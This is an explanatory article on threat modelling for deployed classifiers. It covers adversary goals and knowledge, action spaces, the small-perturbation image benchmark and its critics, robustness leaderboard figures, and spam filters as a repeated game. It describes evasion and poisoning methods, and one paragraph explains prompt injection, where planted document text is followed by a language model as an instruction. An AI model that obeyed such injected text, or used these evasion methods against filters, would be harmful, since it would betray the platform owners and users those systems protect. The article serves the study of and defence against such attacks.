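# Threat modelling for deployed classifiers whose owners and users have opposed interests

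## Owners, users and the parts of a threat model

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. A spam filter sorts email into spam and legitimate mail, and a facial age check sorts faces into old enough and too young. Engineers usually build classifiers by machine learning. They collect examples whose correct category is known, and a training algorithm adjusts a mathematical model until its outputs match those labels. Threat modelling, a practice from computer security, means writing down who would like a system to fail, what they know, what they can do and what they are likely to try, so that designers can decide which protections are worth building. It applies to a classifier when the people who supply the inputs gain from wrong outputs. Spammers are an old example. Newer ones are job applicants, scientific authors and children facing an age check,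 few of whom would call themselves attackers.

### Two kinds of error and one large assumption

Security researchers call the category that the owner wants to catch the positive one. A false positive is then a harmless input that the classifier flags, such as an invoice that lands in the spam folder, and a false negative is a harmful input that it lets through. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) treats false negatives as a threat to integrity, because hostile inputs reach whatever the system protects, and false positives as a threat to availability, because the system turns away legitimate users. Most classifiers produce a score and the owner picks the cut-off, so a stricter setting reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The two errors also differ in how much harm they do, since losing an important email is usually worse than seeing one advertisement.

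Developers normally estimate these error rates on labelled data that they kept out of training. In k-fold cross-validation, for instance, they split the data into k parts and test on each part in turn after training on the others. The resulting score predicts performance in use only if future inputs statistically resemble the collected ones, which researchers call the stationarity assumption. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, write the distribution of the data as p(X, Y) = p(Y) · p(X | Y), where Y is the true category (legitimate or malicious) and X is the set of measured features. An adversary can change p(Y) by sending more malicious inputs, or p(X | Y) by changing what those inputs look like. If a filter catches 99 of every 100 spam messages in its test set, and spammers then switch to a style of message that it catches half the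 time, the test score is still accurate for the old spam but overstates how much of the new spam the filter catches.

Data also drift for innocent reasons, such as new slang or better cameras, but ordinary drift has no aim, whereas an adversary looks for inputs that the model gets wrong. Much then depends on who moves first, as Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) discuss in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. If adversaries choose a method without reference to the model, their inputs form a distribution like any other, and the owner can collect samples and retrain. If the owner has to deploy first, adversaries can fit their inputs to the model they find. Owners of live systems are mostly in that second position, at least until the next update. Because owners cannot sample attacks that nobody has tried yet, Biggio and colleagues recommend a "what-if" analysis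 before deployment. The owner describes plausible adversaries, which is the threat model, then simulates what they would do and measures the damage.

### Who can be the adversary

The owner is the party that deploys the classifier and acts on its output. The input supplier provides the thing to be classified. The customer, who pays for the service or relies on it, may be someone else, and the classifier's decisions can also affect third parties who never use the system. An adversary is anyone who gains from a classifier's error and acts to cause it. The term implies no moral judgement and covers both a criminal gang and a fourteen-year-old trying to watch an age-restricted video.

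The threat model for a webmail spam filter needs to cover more adversaries than spammers, and false positives as well as false negatives. The provider owns the filter, account holders are the provider's customers, and anybody with an email address can supply an input. Spammers want false negatives, but *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) also describes an unscrupulous business owner who wants false positives, so that a competitor never receives email orders from potential customers. Huang and colleagues identify the provider's customers as possible adversaries too. People who run a filter for their own small office have little reason to corrupt it, but a public webmail service has many users, some of them malicious, who may deliberately mislabel the messages from which the filter learns. Huang and colleagues also raise the possibility of adversaries inside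 the owner's organisation, but leave it for later work.

An owner has to estimate the adversary's incentive separately from the harm, because a successful attacker's gain may not match the defender's loss. The fourteen-year-old gains an evening's viewing, while the website may face action from a regulator. Barreno and colleagues assumed in 2010 that whatever the adversary wins the owner loses, but they did so for ease of exposition and noted that their arguments did not need the assumption. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, call it wrong as economics for this reason.

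### Goal, knowledge, capabilities, strategy

A threat model usually has four elements, the adversary's goal, knowledge, capability and strategy, which several groups assembled over about eight years. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, sorted attacks on learning systems along three axes: whether the adversary influences training or only later inputs, whether the attack targets particular inputs or any that work, and whether it violates integrity or availability. Their 2010 paper placed this taxonomy within an explicit threat model, which it defined as a profile of attackers' motivation and capabilities. Huang and colleagues added privacy to the properties an adversary might violate and treated the adversary's knowledge separately. Biggio and colleagues then combined goal, knowledge and capability in one model and derived strategy from them, since a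 rational adversary with a given goal, knowledge and capabilities has a best strategy, which a designer can work out and simulate.

The goal specifies which error the adversary wants, and on which inputs. A spammer with a thousand variants of an advertisement needs only some of them to arrive, while a job applicant needs their own application to succeed. In security the most common goal is evasion, which practitioners understand as getting past a detector by any route. Machine-learning papers tend to use the word for a technique. For example, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes evasion attacks as modifying inputs to a trained model so that its predictions change. Apruzzese and colleagues want to reserve the word for the goal, because an adversary can also achieve it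 by corrupting the training data or by avoiding the model entirely. In that usage, evasion means getting an input past the whole system when the owner wants to catch it, so an image that fools the model does not count if a human moderator then deletes it.

The adversary's knowledge can include the learning algorithm, the features the system measures, the training data, the finished model's parameters and any feedback the system gives. Huang and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that security should not rest on secrets the owner cannot realistically keep. They also warn that assuming an all-knowing adversary may be far too pessimistic. Many papers summarise knowledge as "white-box" (everything), "black-box" (little or nothing) and "grey-box" (something in between), but they do not always use these labels in the same way. Apruzzese and colleagues found that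 one paper's grey-box adversary, who knows the model in detail but not its training data, matches another paper's white-box adversary. It is clearer to refer to full or limited knowledge of a named component.

An adversary's capabilities are what it can change or observe, and to what extent. The sender of an email controls its text completely and its route and arrival time partially, but cannot change the information that mail servers add along the way. Another capability is query access, the ability to submit inputs and see the system's output. The adversary learns more from a numerical score than from a yes or no, but even a message such as "Request denied" is useful to someone who can ask repeatedly. Knowledge and capabilities have to be assessed together, because an adversary who knows more may need fewer queries. Barreno and colleagues reasoned in 2006 that an adversary who knows nothing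 about the kind of boundary a classifier draws might need a number of queries proportional to the size of the space of possible inputs, while one who knows the learning algorithm might need only a few well-chosen ones.

Strategy is the plan that follows from the other three parts, and it depends mostly on the resources each possible plan requires. Apruzzese and colleagues are sceptical of threat models in which an adversary with little knowledge and few powers carries out a very sophisticated attack. If a simpler plan reaches the same goal, a real adversary will probably choose it.

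### Why the model is the wrong unit

All four elements can describe either the model or the whole system around it, and they differ between the two. In a deployed system, other components first receive and prepare the input, perhaps by resizing an image or extracting text from a file. The model then produces a score, and further rules, or people, turn the score into a decision. Some inputs never reach a model because a list of known bad examples catches them first. At Facebook, for example, the content classifier is the last of four defensive layers. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) holds that a model can be only as secure as the system that hosts it.

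Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that a threat model must set out the adversary's view of every component, and two attacks they review show why. In one, researchers exploited the step that prepares images for an object-recognition model. The step changed the image's content, and the model correctly labelled the altered image, so testing the model alone would have shown no error. In the other, researchers made real autonomous cars stop for "phantom" human figures with no depth. The cars responded as their developers intended, since a vehicle ought to give priority to anything shaped like a person, and the attack exploited that policy. Considering every component can also show an advantage for the owner, because an adversary who knows a model perfectly but knows nothing of the steps before it has only limited knowledge of the system.

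Classifiers built on language models are also open to prompt injection, in which someone places text in a document so that the model reading it follows the text as an instruction. This works because the application combines untrusted input with a prompt from a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranked prompt injection first among risks to language-model applications in August 2026, although a ranking by recorded incidents would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP's explanation is that teams fight injection hard, so few clean cases reach a public database. That may be right, but the low count could also mean that the threat is still uncommon. In either case, OWASP gives sound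 advice, which is to assume that an injected instruction will eventually get through and to limit what the model may do and where its output may go.

Apruzzese and colleagues classify systems by how much of them an adversary can see. An open system has public source code, as with OpenPilot, a program for autonomous driving. In a closed system, people can use the product but cannot inspect its code or components. Google Translate is their example of a closed system that anyone can use freely, while others charge a fee or cap the number of queries. Only privileged people, such as developers or administrators, control and configure an invisible system, and everyone else may be unable to tell whether it acted, when, why, or what changed as a result. For example, an employee whose connection slows down on an office network cannot easily know whether a monitoring system flagged the traffic, an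 administrator stepped in, or the line was busy.

Whether a system is open, closed or invisible depends on who is looking at it. Every system is open to its own developers, and a system that is invisible to employees may be only closed to the administrator who bought it. Invisibility makes query access less useful to an adversary, who may still be able to submit inputs easily but will find it hard to learn from them when the response arrives late or mixes the classifier's output with decisions made elsewhere.

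### What the adversary can submit

The set of inputs that an adversary is able and willing to submit distinguishes applications more than any other capability does. Gilmer and colleagues call this set the action space and identify five versions of it. In two of them, the adversary receives an original input, called the starting point, and must alter it.

The narrowest rule is indistinguishable change, under which the adversary receives an input, such as a photograph, and may alter it only in ways that no human could detect beside the original. Research on image classifiers made this case famous by showing that tiny changes to pixel values can cause gross errors. Gilmer and colleagues searched for a real product or service in which this rule would bind an adversary and, as of July 2018, had found no compelling example. This is the root of their criticism of tests built on small alterations.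 Adversaries often benefit from being inconspicuous, since they can deny the attack or keep using it for longer, but this is a preference they can drop when it gets in the way.

Under content-preserving change, the adversary must still start from a particular original, but may alter it as visibly as they like as long as it remains recognisably the same thing. For example, someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that compares the stream with the copyrighted broadcast. They can crop the picture or add a large border, and viewers will accept this as long as they can follow the fight.

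In the third version, the adversary has no original to preserve and may submit any non-suspicious input, meaning anything a human observer would take for a real one. Gilmer and colleagues imagine a group of people banned from a site where cameras compare faces with a list and guards watch for odd behaviour. Any member of the group may try to enter in any disguise, as long as the guards see an ordinary, mostly uncovered face. It doesn't matter how much the disguise changes the wearer's face, because the guards have never seen that face.

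Email spam is an example of the fourth version, content-constrained input. The sender can give the message any form that still delivers its content, such as an advertisement. Malicious software is constrained in the same way, since it must still perform its function. Whether a person would recognize the attack matters less here than in the guarded building, because spam that reaches the inbox can make money even when it is obviously spam.

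The last case is unconstrained input, where the attacker can present anything to the classifier. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition, for example, can show it any object or image, with nobody watching. The thief still has to show the camera something physical, but Gilmer and colleagues treat such limits as a separate matter that can apply in any of the five cases.

These versions differ largely in who sees the input and whose side those people are on. The boxing audience colludes with the adversary, the guards work against the intruders, and the phone thief has no audience. Removing the guards from the banned group's building changes the case from non-suspicious to unconstrained input, even though the cameras and model stay the same. An owner can therefore change the action space without retraining anything. A defence tested against a narrow action space may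 also fail in a wider one. For example, every indistinguishable change to a photograph preserves its content, but most content-preserving changes are easy to see.

The starting point should be specified as carefully as the permitted alteration, because measuring how much the adversary changed requires an original. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a real example of image spam, an advertisement that its author made from scratch to get past a filter, so there is no earlier innocent picture to compare it with. Where an original does exist, it also matters who chose it. Barreno and colleagues had already distinguished the spammer who needs to deliver one particular message from the spammer who is content to deliver any.

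An adversary who is willing to post any prohibited image is more likely to succeed than one who must post a specific image. Suppose a detector misses 1 per cent of the prohibited images uploaded to a social network. An adversary who must post one specific image, no more likely than average to be missed, succeeds with probability 0.01 unless they alter it. Another adversary has n prohibited images and only wants to get one of them onto the site. If the detector's misses are independent, at least one image gets through with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 63 per cent when n is 100, even though this adversary alters nothing and needs no knowledge of the model. Halving the detector's miss rate would reduce that probability to about 39 per cent, while suspending the account after ten blocked uploads would reduce it to about 10 per cent.

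## The small-perturbation image benchmark

The small-perturbation benchmark is the best-known laboratory test of a classifier's resistance to attack. Researchers take photographs that a model labels correctly, change the pixels very slightly, and count how many labels become wrong. The benchmark's formulas imply an adversary with a particular goal, knowledge and set of capabilities. That adversary has little in common with most of the people who attack deployed systems.

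### How the score works

Interest in the test grew after 2014, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in neural networks. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini shows a typical example. A leading model identifies a photograph of a tabby cat with 88 per cent confidence, but after a change that people can hardly see, it labels the picture guacamole with 99 per cent confidence.

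The search for such a change resembles training. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. The attack leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the pixels to increase the loss. The gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, guides each step. In symbols, the adversary looks for

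δ* = arg max L(x + δ, y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, δ the change to the pixel values and L the loss. The norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change, and ε is the largest size allowed. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, researchers often use the largest change to any single value as the norm and set ε to 8/255. This means the adversary may change each pixel's red, green and blue values by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

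The benchmark then averages the errors over the data:

adversarial error = E[ 1( f(x + δ*) ≠ y ) ], with (x, y) drawn from p(x, y)

The model's label for an input is f(x), and 1(…) equals one when the label is wrong and zero when it is right. E is the average over images from the same distribution as the test data. Papers usually report robust accuracy, which is one minus the adversarial error, or the share of images the model still labels correctly under attack. If the search always found the worst permitted change, the adversarial error would be the probability that a random image lies within distance ε of one the model gets wrong. Gilmer and colleagues point out that this is an average over the data and guarantees nothing about any particular image.

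### The adversary that the formulas imply

The adversary in this benchmark seeks any wrong label, and all mistakes count equally. Someone who wants to post a prohibited picture, by contrast, gains nothing when the filter blocks an innocent one. The adversary starts from an image drawn at random from the data and cannot swap it for an easier one. It can make changes up to ε without penalty but none beyond ε, as if a spammer could freely alter three words of a message but never a fourth. The formulas have no term for queries, working hours or the risk of losing an account.

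The owner moves first, because f is already fixed when the adversary starts to search. This is realistic for most live systems. But in the usual version, the adversary also has full knowledge of the model, including all its parameters. The average covers only attacked images, so the attack rate p, the share of all inputs that come from adversaries, is 1. The classifier f is only the model, with no file conversion before it and no rule or moderator after it.

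The limit on change is the hardest assumption to connect with a real person's situation. Of the five action spaces, it most closely matches indistinguishable change, but a norm is a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel changes many pixel values and usually produces a large norm, yet few viewers will see the difference. Two altered images can also be equally far from the original by the same norm, even though one looks nearly identical to it and the other is obviously damaged. Raising ε therefore allows some changes that anyone would spot while still excluding others that nobody would. How noticeable a change is also depends on how long people look and whether they have a reason to search for differences.

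Gilmer and colleagues found these rules, stated or implied, in well over fifty papers on defences, many of which cited security as their motive. As of July 2018, the group knew of no applied work that both used the rules to secure a real system and included threat modelling for it.

### Cheaper ways to cause the same error

Papers on defences often justified the benchmark's rules with the example of an attacker who alters a stop sign so subtly that people see nothing wrong but self-driving cars fail to recognise it. Gilmer and colleagues compare this with knocking the sign over. The subtle attack takes effort and expertise, may not work on the model inside a particular car, and has to survive changes in light, viewing angle and image size. Knocking the sign over requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. The best argument for the subtle attack is that somebody will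 probably notice and repair a fallen sign, while an altered one might stay in place for months. Even so, an attacker who wants a crash at one junction has little reason to choose the harder method.

The comparison also changes what the owner should build. Signs blow over in the wind, some junctions are missing signs, and some pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them. A car needs a control system that copes with all of this, and such a system also protects against vandals. A sign classifier that resisted subtle alterations but made more mistakes on ordinary signs would not obviously make the car safer.

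Other popular examples are also weak because a person may look at the input later. One paper proposed a number plate altered so that traffic cameras misread it. But people can review the photographs, and a driver ticketed by mistake can contest the ticket, so a misreading mainly leads to human review. A driver who wanted to avoid fines would prefer a plate that neither the software nor a clerk could read. Another paper imagined a cheque that a machine would read as a larger amount. Forgers already cheat banks without fooling any model, and a bank teller who compared the image with the transaction would quickly notice the mismatch.

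An adversary can also succeed by submitting unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong, as with the hundred prohibited images. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test-set attack. It works against any classifier with a test error above zero, and a defence that raises the test error makes it easier. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, the ordinary CIFAR-10 model labels 94.78 per cent of unaltered images correctly, so an adversary who submits random images needs about 19 attempts, on average, to find an error. A well-known 2018 defence by Aleksander Madry and colleagues labels 87.14 per cent correctly, which reduces the average to about eight.

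The order reverses when an adversary with full knowledge of the model makes small changes to the images. The ordinary model gets every image wrong, while the 2018 defence still gets 44.04 per cent right. Which model is safer depends on whether the adversary needs one particular image to be misclassified or will settle for any.

Gilmer and colleagues found people carrying out something like the test-set attack for fun. *Not Hotdog* was a popular phone app that decided whether a picture showed a hot dog. On Twitter, they found users who had fooled it with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume, presumably without any expertise in machine learning. People post only their successes, so these pictures can't be used to estimate an error rate. They do show how amateurs behave when they can submit any picture and see the answer at once, and none of these users worried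 about keeping a change small.

### A 2018 exercise with visible changes

Gilmer and colleagues used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to test how much a good benchmark score means when an attacker has a wider range of actions. The strongest defence for MNIST was again by Madry and colleagues. It was designed to withstand changes of up to 0.3 to each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and many researchers had tried and failed to break it within that limit.

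The experiment represented a content filter that has to block compromising pictures of a particular person. People who upload such pictures can alter them in any way that preserves their content, so the researchers required only that the original digit remain clear. Their first attack changed only background pixels outside a narrow margin around the digit, and it reduced the defended model's accuracy to 0 per cent. The second drew a line across the image at a random angle. It used no information about the model's parameters, design or training data, and found an error after a median of six queries.

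Neither result refutes the original defence, which never covered changes of this size. The exercise is old and used one model on a very simple data set, so the numbers do not carry over to current systems, but its geometry still matters. The altered digits were so far from the originals that a limit wide enough to include them would also have included pictures of other digits. No model could assign the same label everywhere within such a limit and still classify digits correctly. An owner who fears visible editing therefore cannot get protection just by training against a larger ε.

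Gilmer and colleagues suggest a different test. Researchers would collect several families of changes that preserve an image's content, such as added lines or altered backgrounds, and leave at least one family out of training. The model's accuracy on the missing family would indicate how it might handle an alteration its designers had not thought of. The test would not reproduce an intelligent adversary, who looks for the worst case, but many real adversaries try things until something works.

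### Scores that a better attack overturns

The benchmark is hard to score even within its own rules. Finding the worst permitted change is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Researchers use approximate searches, but a weak search misses errors and makes the model look more robust than it is. By mid-2018, Carlini and two co-authors had shown that 18 published defences were less robust than their designers had reported.

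One warning sign is hardness inversion, in which a model appears to do better against a strictly more powerful adversary. Suppose one adversary must make a model label a cat as a dog, while another succeeds with any wrong label. Every success for the first is also a success for the second, so the model's true accuracy cannot be higher against the second. If a paper reports 60 per cent accuracy against the first and 70 per cent against the second, the search for any wrong label has missed errors. The same reasoning applies to knowledge, because an adversary with full knowledge can use the methods of one with less.

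Carlini's talk includes an extreme case from a leading security conference. The defended classifier was 92 per cent accurate on unaltered images, but when Carlini ran its designers' own attack on some of them, accuracy rose to 100 per cent. An adversary can always choose to change nothing, so an attack that improves accuracy must be faulty. Carlini reversed the direction of the search by changing one character in the code, and accuracy fell to 5 per cent.

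RobustBench reduces this problem by running the same four attacks, known together as AutoAttack, on every model and recording a lower score when a stronger attack succeeds. The April 2026 list gives these figures for CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. The table leaves out 2022, when no new model beat the earlier ones.

| Most robust new model of the year | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under the best known attack |
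|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, for comparison | 94.78% | 0% |
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Robust accuracy rose by nearly 22 percentage points between 2018 and 2020 but by only about 8 over the next four years. With the best model on the list, small changes still turn a correct label into a wrong one for about 20 images in every 100. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) took 98 defended CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard, all dating from 2018 to 2024. The lack of newer entries may be partly because many researchers have moved on to language models.

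The ranking depends on the attack. MeanSparse, a 2024 model, scores 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack, which would put it first, but a stronger attack lowers its score to 73.10 per cent and its rank to second. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang, Carlini et al., 2025) describes robustness to small changes as a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved after a decade of work.

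### Why researchers defend the benchmark

Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both the 2018 critique and an earlier paper that helped establish the benchmark. According to the critique, he and his earlier co-authors meant small changes to be a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped its solution would carry over to other problems. The most successful defences trained directly on the benchmark's measure, and they did not seem to help much against other adversaries.

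In the critique itself, Goodfellow also disagrees with one of its main arguments. His co-authors argue that a model that errs over more of the input space should be easier to attack, so a defence that raises ordinary test error probably makes a system less secure. Goodfellow replies that the amount of space the errors occupy is usually irrelevant. An attacker cares whether errors are easy to find, whether they recur reliably and whether the same ones work on many models.

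Goodfellow's example is the fast gradient sign method, an early attack that takes a single step along the gradient. For a given model, it produces one altered version of each image. These altered images have measure zero in the input space, so random testing would practically never find them. Yet nearly all of them cause errors on most undefended models, and an attacker can produce one at will. The critique itself cites a result that gives Goodfellow some support. On one artificial data set, an adversary could reliably find errors in a model whose ordinary error rate was below one in a hundred million.

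The disagreement is largely about whether to expect an adversary who will accept any error or one who needs an error on a particular input. Goodfellow recommends that designers approximate the conditions in which they will deploy the model, which allows for either adversary. It is usually unrealistic to assume that an attacker is never present or always present.

Another defence of the benchmark is that it proves a certain kind of failure exists, whether or not anyone would ever attack a system that way. In *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019), the researcher Catherine Olsson distinguishes the two things in the title, which experts usually keep apart but journalists and policymakers often confuse. The altered cat is an unsolved research problem, because it shows that a model can do very well on its test set and still misclassify images almost identical to ones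 it handles correctly. Carlini similarly calls the guacamole example "not a real threat" but evidence of something fundamental about machine-learning models.

Olsson adds that people can search for a model's errors without meaning to. A company that tests thousands of inputs and keeps those that attract the most clicks may select the ones that a model misjudges. Carlini argues for worst-case tests on the grounds that if someone trying hard cannot make a system fail, chance is unlikely to do so either.

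Rando and colleagues recognise two good reasons for this kind of research, studying real vulnerabilities and advancing scientific understanding, and they want researchers to state in each paper which one applies. For scientific understanding, they favour narrow, formal problems, where researchers can measure progress and compare methods. They doubt that a field that cannot solve those problems will solve the vaguer ones in language models. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) is an example of continuing scientific use. It compares robust models from RobustBench and elsewhere with human judgement, and its question does not involve an attacker.

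Rando and colleagues also describe robustness to small changes as necessary but not sufficient for wider robustness. A bad score is therefore more informative to an owner than a good one. If tiny changes can defeat a model, so can any adversary who is free to edit the image and knows enough to find those changes.

### How research assumptions compare with deployed systems

To find out how common such assumptions were in security research, Apruzzese and colleagues analysed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. About 63 per cent of the papers ran their evaluations on image data and only 5 per cent on malware, phishing or network intrusion. About 89 per cent considered only neural networks. Only 20 per cent experimented on real machine-learning systems, and 27 per cent never mentioned cost. Many of those that tried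 to measure cost left out the attacker's time and expertise.

The survey does not cover machine-learning conferences, so it describes only part of the field, though it is the part where one would expect the most interest in real attackers. Apruzzese and colleagues stress that each paper is legitimate by itself, and that the gaps appear only across the papers as a whole. They also found improvements, including more attack papers in which the adversary has a limited number of queries or sees only one part of the system, but most defence papers assumed an attacker with perfect knowledge.

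*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey on how often outsiders have that knowledge. Between April and July 2023, the researchers recruited 271 people who build AI systems through social media, professional networks and online communities. The unpaid participants each filled in an anonymous questionnaire about one of their own projects. The questions covered whether a third party could reach the training data, submit inputs, see outputs or obtain the model itself.

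Only 4.1 per cent of participants reported that outsiders could both submit inputs and access the model, the conditions for a full-knowledge attack. Another 34.6 per cent said outsiders could submit inputs but not access the model, and nearly half said outsiders could not query their model at all. Gradient-based attacks do matter for some production systems, such as Gmail's file-type classifier, but in this sample the benchmark's usual adversary would seldom have had the necessary access.

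Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries that attacks need with the number that owners allow. Of the limited-knowledge attack papers they considered, eight described attacks that needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, and two described attacks that needed fewer. About 16 per cent of the practitioners allowed fewer than 100 queries, a similar share set no limit, and only 4.8 per cent allowed between 100 and 1,000. An attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on systems that permit more, so the mismatch is smaller than it looks. About 24 per cent of the sample allowed at least 1,000 queries.

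These figures describe AI projects in general, many of which may have no adversary. The sample leans towards Europe, and 70 of the 271 participants answered only part of the questionnaire. Participants could report only the access they knew about, so the figures leave out access gained through stolen models or careless insiders. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that the real exposure may be higher. Practitioners who knew more about AI security gave outsiders no less access than others did. Access may depend more on a product's purpose than on anyone's view of the threat.

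### Recent tests with other limits

The original rules are still in use. *VoteAlign* (November 2026) evaluates methods for detecting altered images. Its adversary has full knowledge of the classifier and may change each pixel value by at most 3/255. The adversary tries only to fool the classifier and makes no attempt to avoid the detectors, which are run on the altered images afterwards. A real adversary who knew about the detector would probably try to avoid it as well.

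*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) opens with a case closer to practice, in which a person edits a prohibited image just enough to get it past a platform's filter while keeping the content recognisable. Its formal model limits the adversary to changes with a small norm, which rules out many of the crops and borders that a real uploader would try first. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) applies the same approach to the software that reads marks on paper ballots, and tries six ways of limiting the change. It was still an open question which of these works best once the ballot has been printed, and scores on digital images alone could not answer it.

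Outside image recognition, some researchers have begun to ask which changes are possible. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) examines systems that detect attacks on computer networks. It moves the measurements of malicious traffic towards the average for harmless traffic, subject to several rules. For example, no measurement may become negative, the number of packets must be whole, and the retransmitted data cannot exceed the total. Even so, an attacker might be unable to produce real traffic with the resulting measurements. The study also warns that a model that labelled everything an attack would appear perfectly robust. A robustness score therefore means little without the false alarm rate.

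*FraudBench* (2026) does something similar for financial data. It sets a fixed limit on changes to rescaled measurements, such as those of a card payment. A higher main score means a model is better at finding fraud without flagging legitimate transactions. For an undefended neural network, the attack reduced this score from 0.433 to 0.075 on one data set and from 0.626 to 0.005 on another. On a third, the score fell only from 0.683 to 0.598, well within the variation between runs.

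Large drops like these show that the model is fragile, but not whether a fraudster could realistically make the changes. Two changes of equal size on the rescaled measurements may differ greatly in difficulty, since spending a little less is easy but building up a long account history takes time. *FraudBench* presents its limit as a first stress test and recommends that later versions count money, profit and the attacker's costs.

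*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) does measure an attacker's effort, though for language models rather than image classifiers. Its measure is the computation an attack uses, which is only a rough proxy for the resources real attackers use. The study also treats all successful attacks as equally valuable, and leaves "how much the outcome is worth the adversarial investment" for future work.

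## Spam and phishing filters

Spammers earn money only from messages that reach people, so spam filters have had adversaries since they first appeared. So have phishing filters, which are meant to stop criminals who imitate a trusted organisation to obtain passwords or payments. Attackers change their methods in response to the filter, so a threat model written before launch soon goes out of date.

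### A game with many rounds

Early statistical filters judged a message by its words. They worked well until spammers began adding words typical of ordinary mail and breaking up telltale words with punctuation. Designers changed the filters to detect these tricks, and spammers moved on to others. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, called this a "never-ending game". Fawcett observed in 2004 that most spam detection research still treated it as a static text classification problem.

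Barreno and colleagues later modelled the contest as a repeated game in which both sides can see earlier rounds and each tries to minimise its total losses. Spammers first try to evade a fixed filter, and the owner's next move is to retrain it against their latest trick.

A spam filter's owner can defend it reactively or proactively. A reactive owner waits for an attack, collects examples and retrains the filter on them, which lets spam through in the meantime but avoids work on attacks that never come. A proactive owner runs a what-if analysis, as Biggio and colleagues recommend, and builds a countermeasure before anyone uses the attack if the simulated damage is large enough. This avoids the wait, but the owner may prepare for the wrong attack.

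Waiting is more reasonable when the adversary has to work on a large scale, because defenders can soon train on examples of a mass attack. Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce a 2022 Twitter exchange in which Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within a few hours if anyone deployed them at scale. Berlin argued that the main expense for a criminal business is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no common feature for defenders to spot, rather than finding an input that fools a model. Battista Biggio, one of the researchers who recommended what-if analysis, replied that searching for such inputs can still expose blind spots, and that defences are meant to make attacks harder. Apruzzese and colleagues think both had a point but were picturing different adversaries, since the attackers in research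 papers tend to be subtle and the ones Sophos meets work in bulk.

Adversaries can also attack the retraining process. Barreno and colleagues describe a spammer who sends harmless messages that share much of their vocabulary with a planned advertisement, so that the filter learns to accept those words before the campaign starts. This works only if the owner retrains on the messages in time. Spammers have also tried to skew Gmail's filter more directly, by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reports at least four large attempts of this kind between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein recommends limiting how much of the training data any small group of users can supply, and comparing each new filter with the old one on the same traffic. The new filter should also have to pass a fixed test of known attacks and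 normal messages before it goes live. These precautions slow retraining but make it harder to manipulate.

### A spammer who counts costs

Dalvi and colleagues wrote the game down as mathematics, with a price on each side's actions. Their starting point was a naive Bayes filter, then the usual kind, which treats each word as separate evidence:

score(x) = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legitimate)]

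Here x is the message and xᵢ is one of its features, such as whether it contains a particular word. Words that are more common in spam raise the score, and words that are more common in legitimate mail lower it. The filter blocks a message when the score exceeds a threshold, which depends on how much each kind of error matters to the owner. In the experiments, each correct decision was worth 1 to the owner, each missed spam message −1, and each blocked legitimate message −10, −100 or −1,000. With a penalty of 10 for blocking legitimate mail, the filter should block a message only if it is more than 5.5 times as likely to be spam as legitimate. With a penalty of 1,000, the ratio has to be more than 500.

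The spammer gains a fixed amount from each delivered message and pays for each change. The best plan is therefore to look for the cheapest disguise:

minimise Σ (cost of each change), subject to Σ (reduction in score) ≥ score(x) − threshold

The spammer uses the cheapest disguise if it costs less than a delivery is worth, and otherwise sends the message unchanged. In the experiments, a delivery was worth 20 and each added word cost 1, so the spammer would break even at 20 words. If each suitable word lowers the score by half a point, a message 6 points over the threshold needs 12 words, so the spammer adds them. A message 15 points over needs 30, which would cost more than the delivery is worth. The small-perturbation benchmark limits the adversary's changes to a fixed distance ε, whereas in this model the limit depends on the spammer's profit.

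The owner can work through the same calculation and use it to build a second filter. For any incoming message x′, that filter considers every spam message that the spammer would have turned into x′, and adds up their probabilities:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over every x that the spammer would turn into x′

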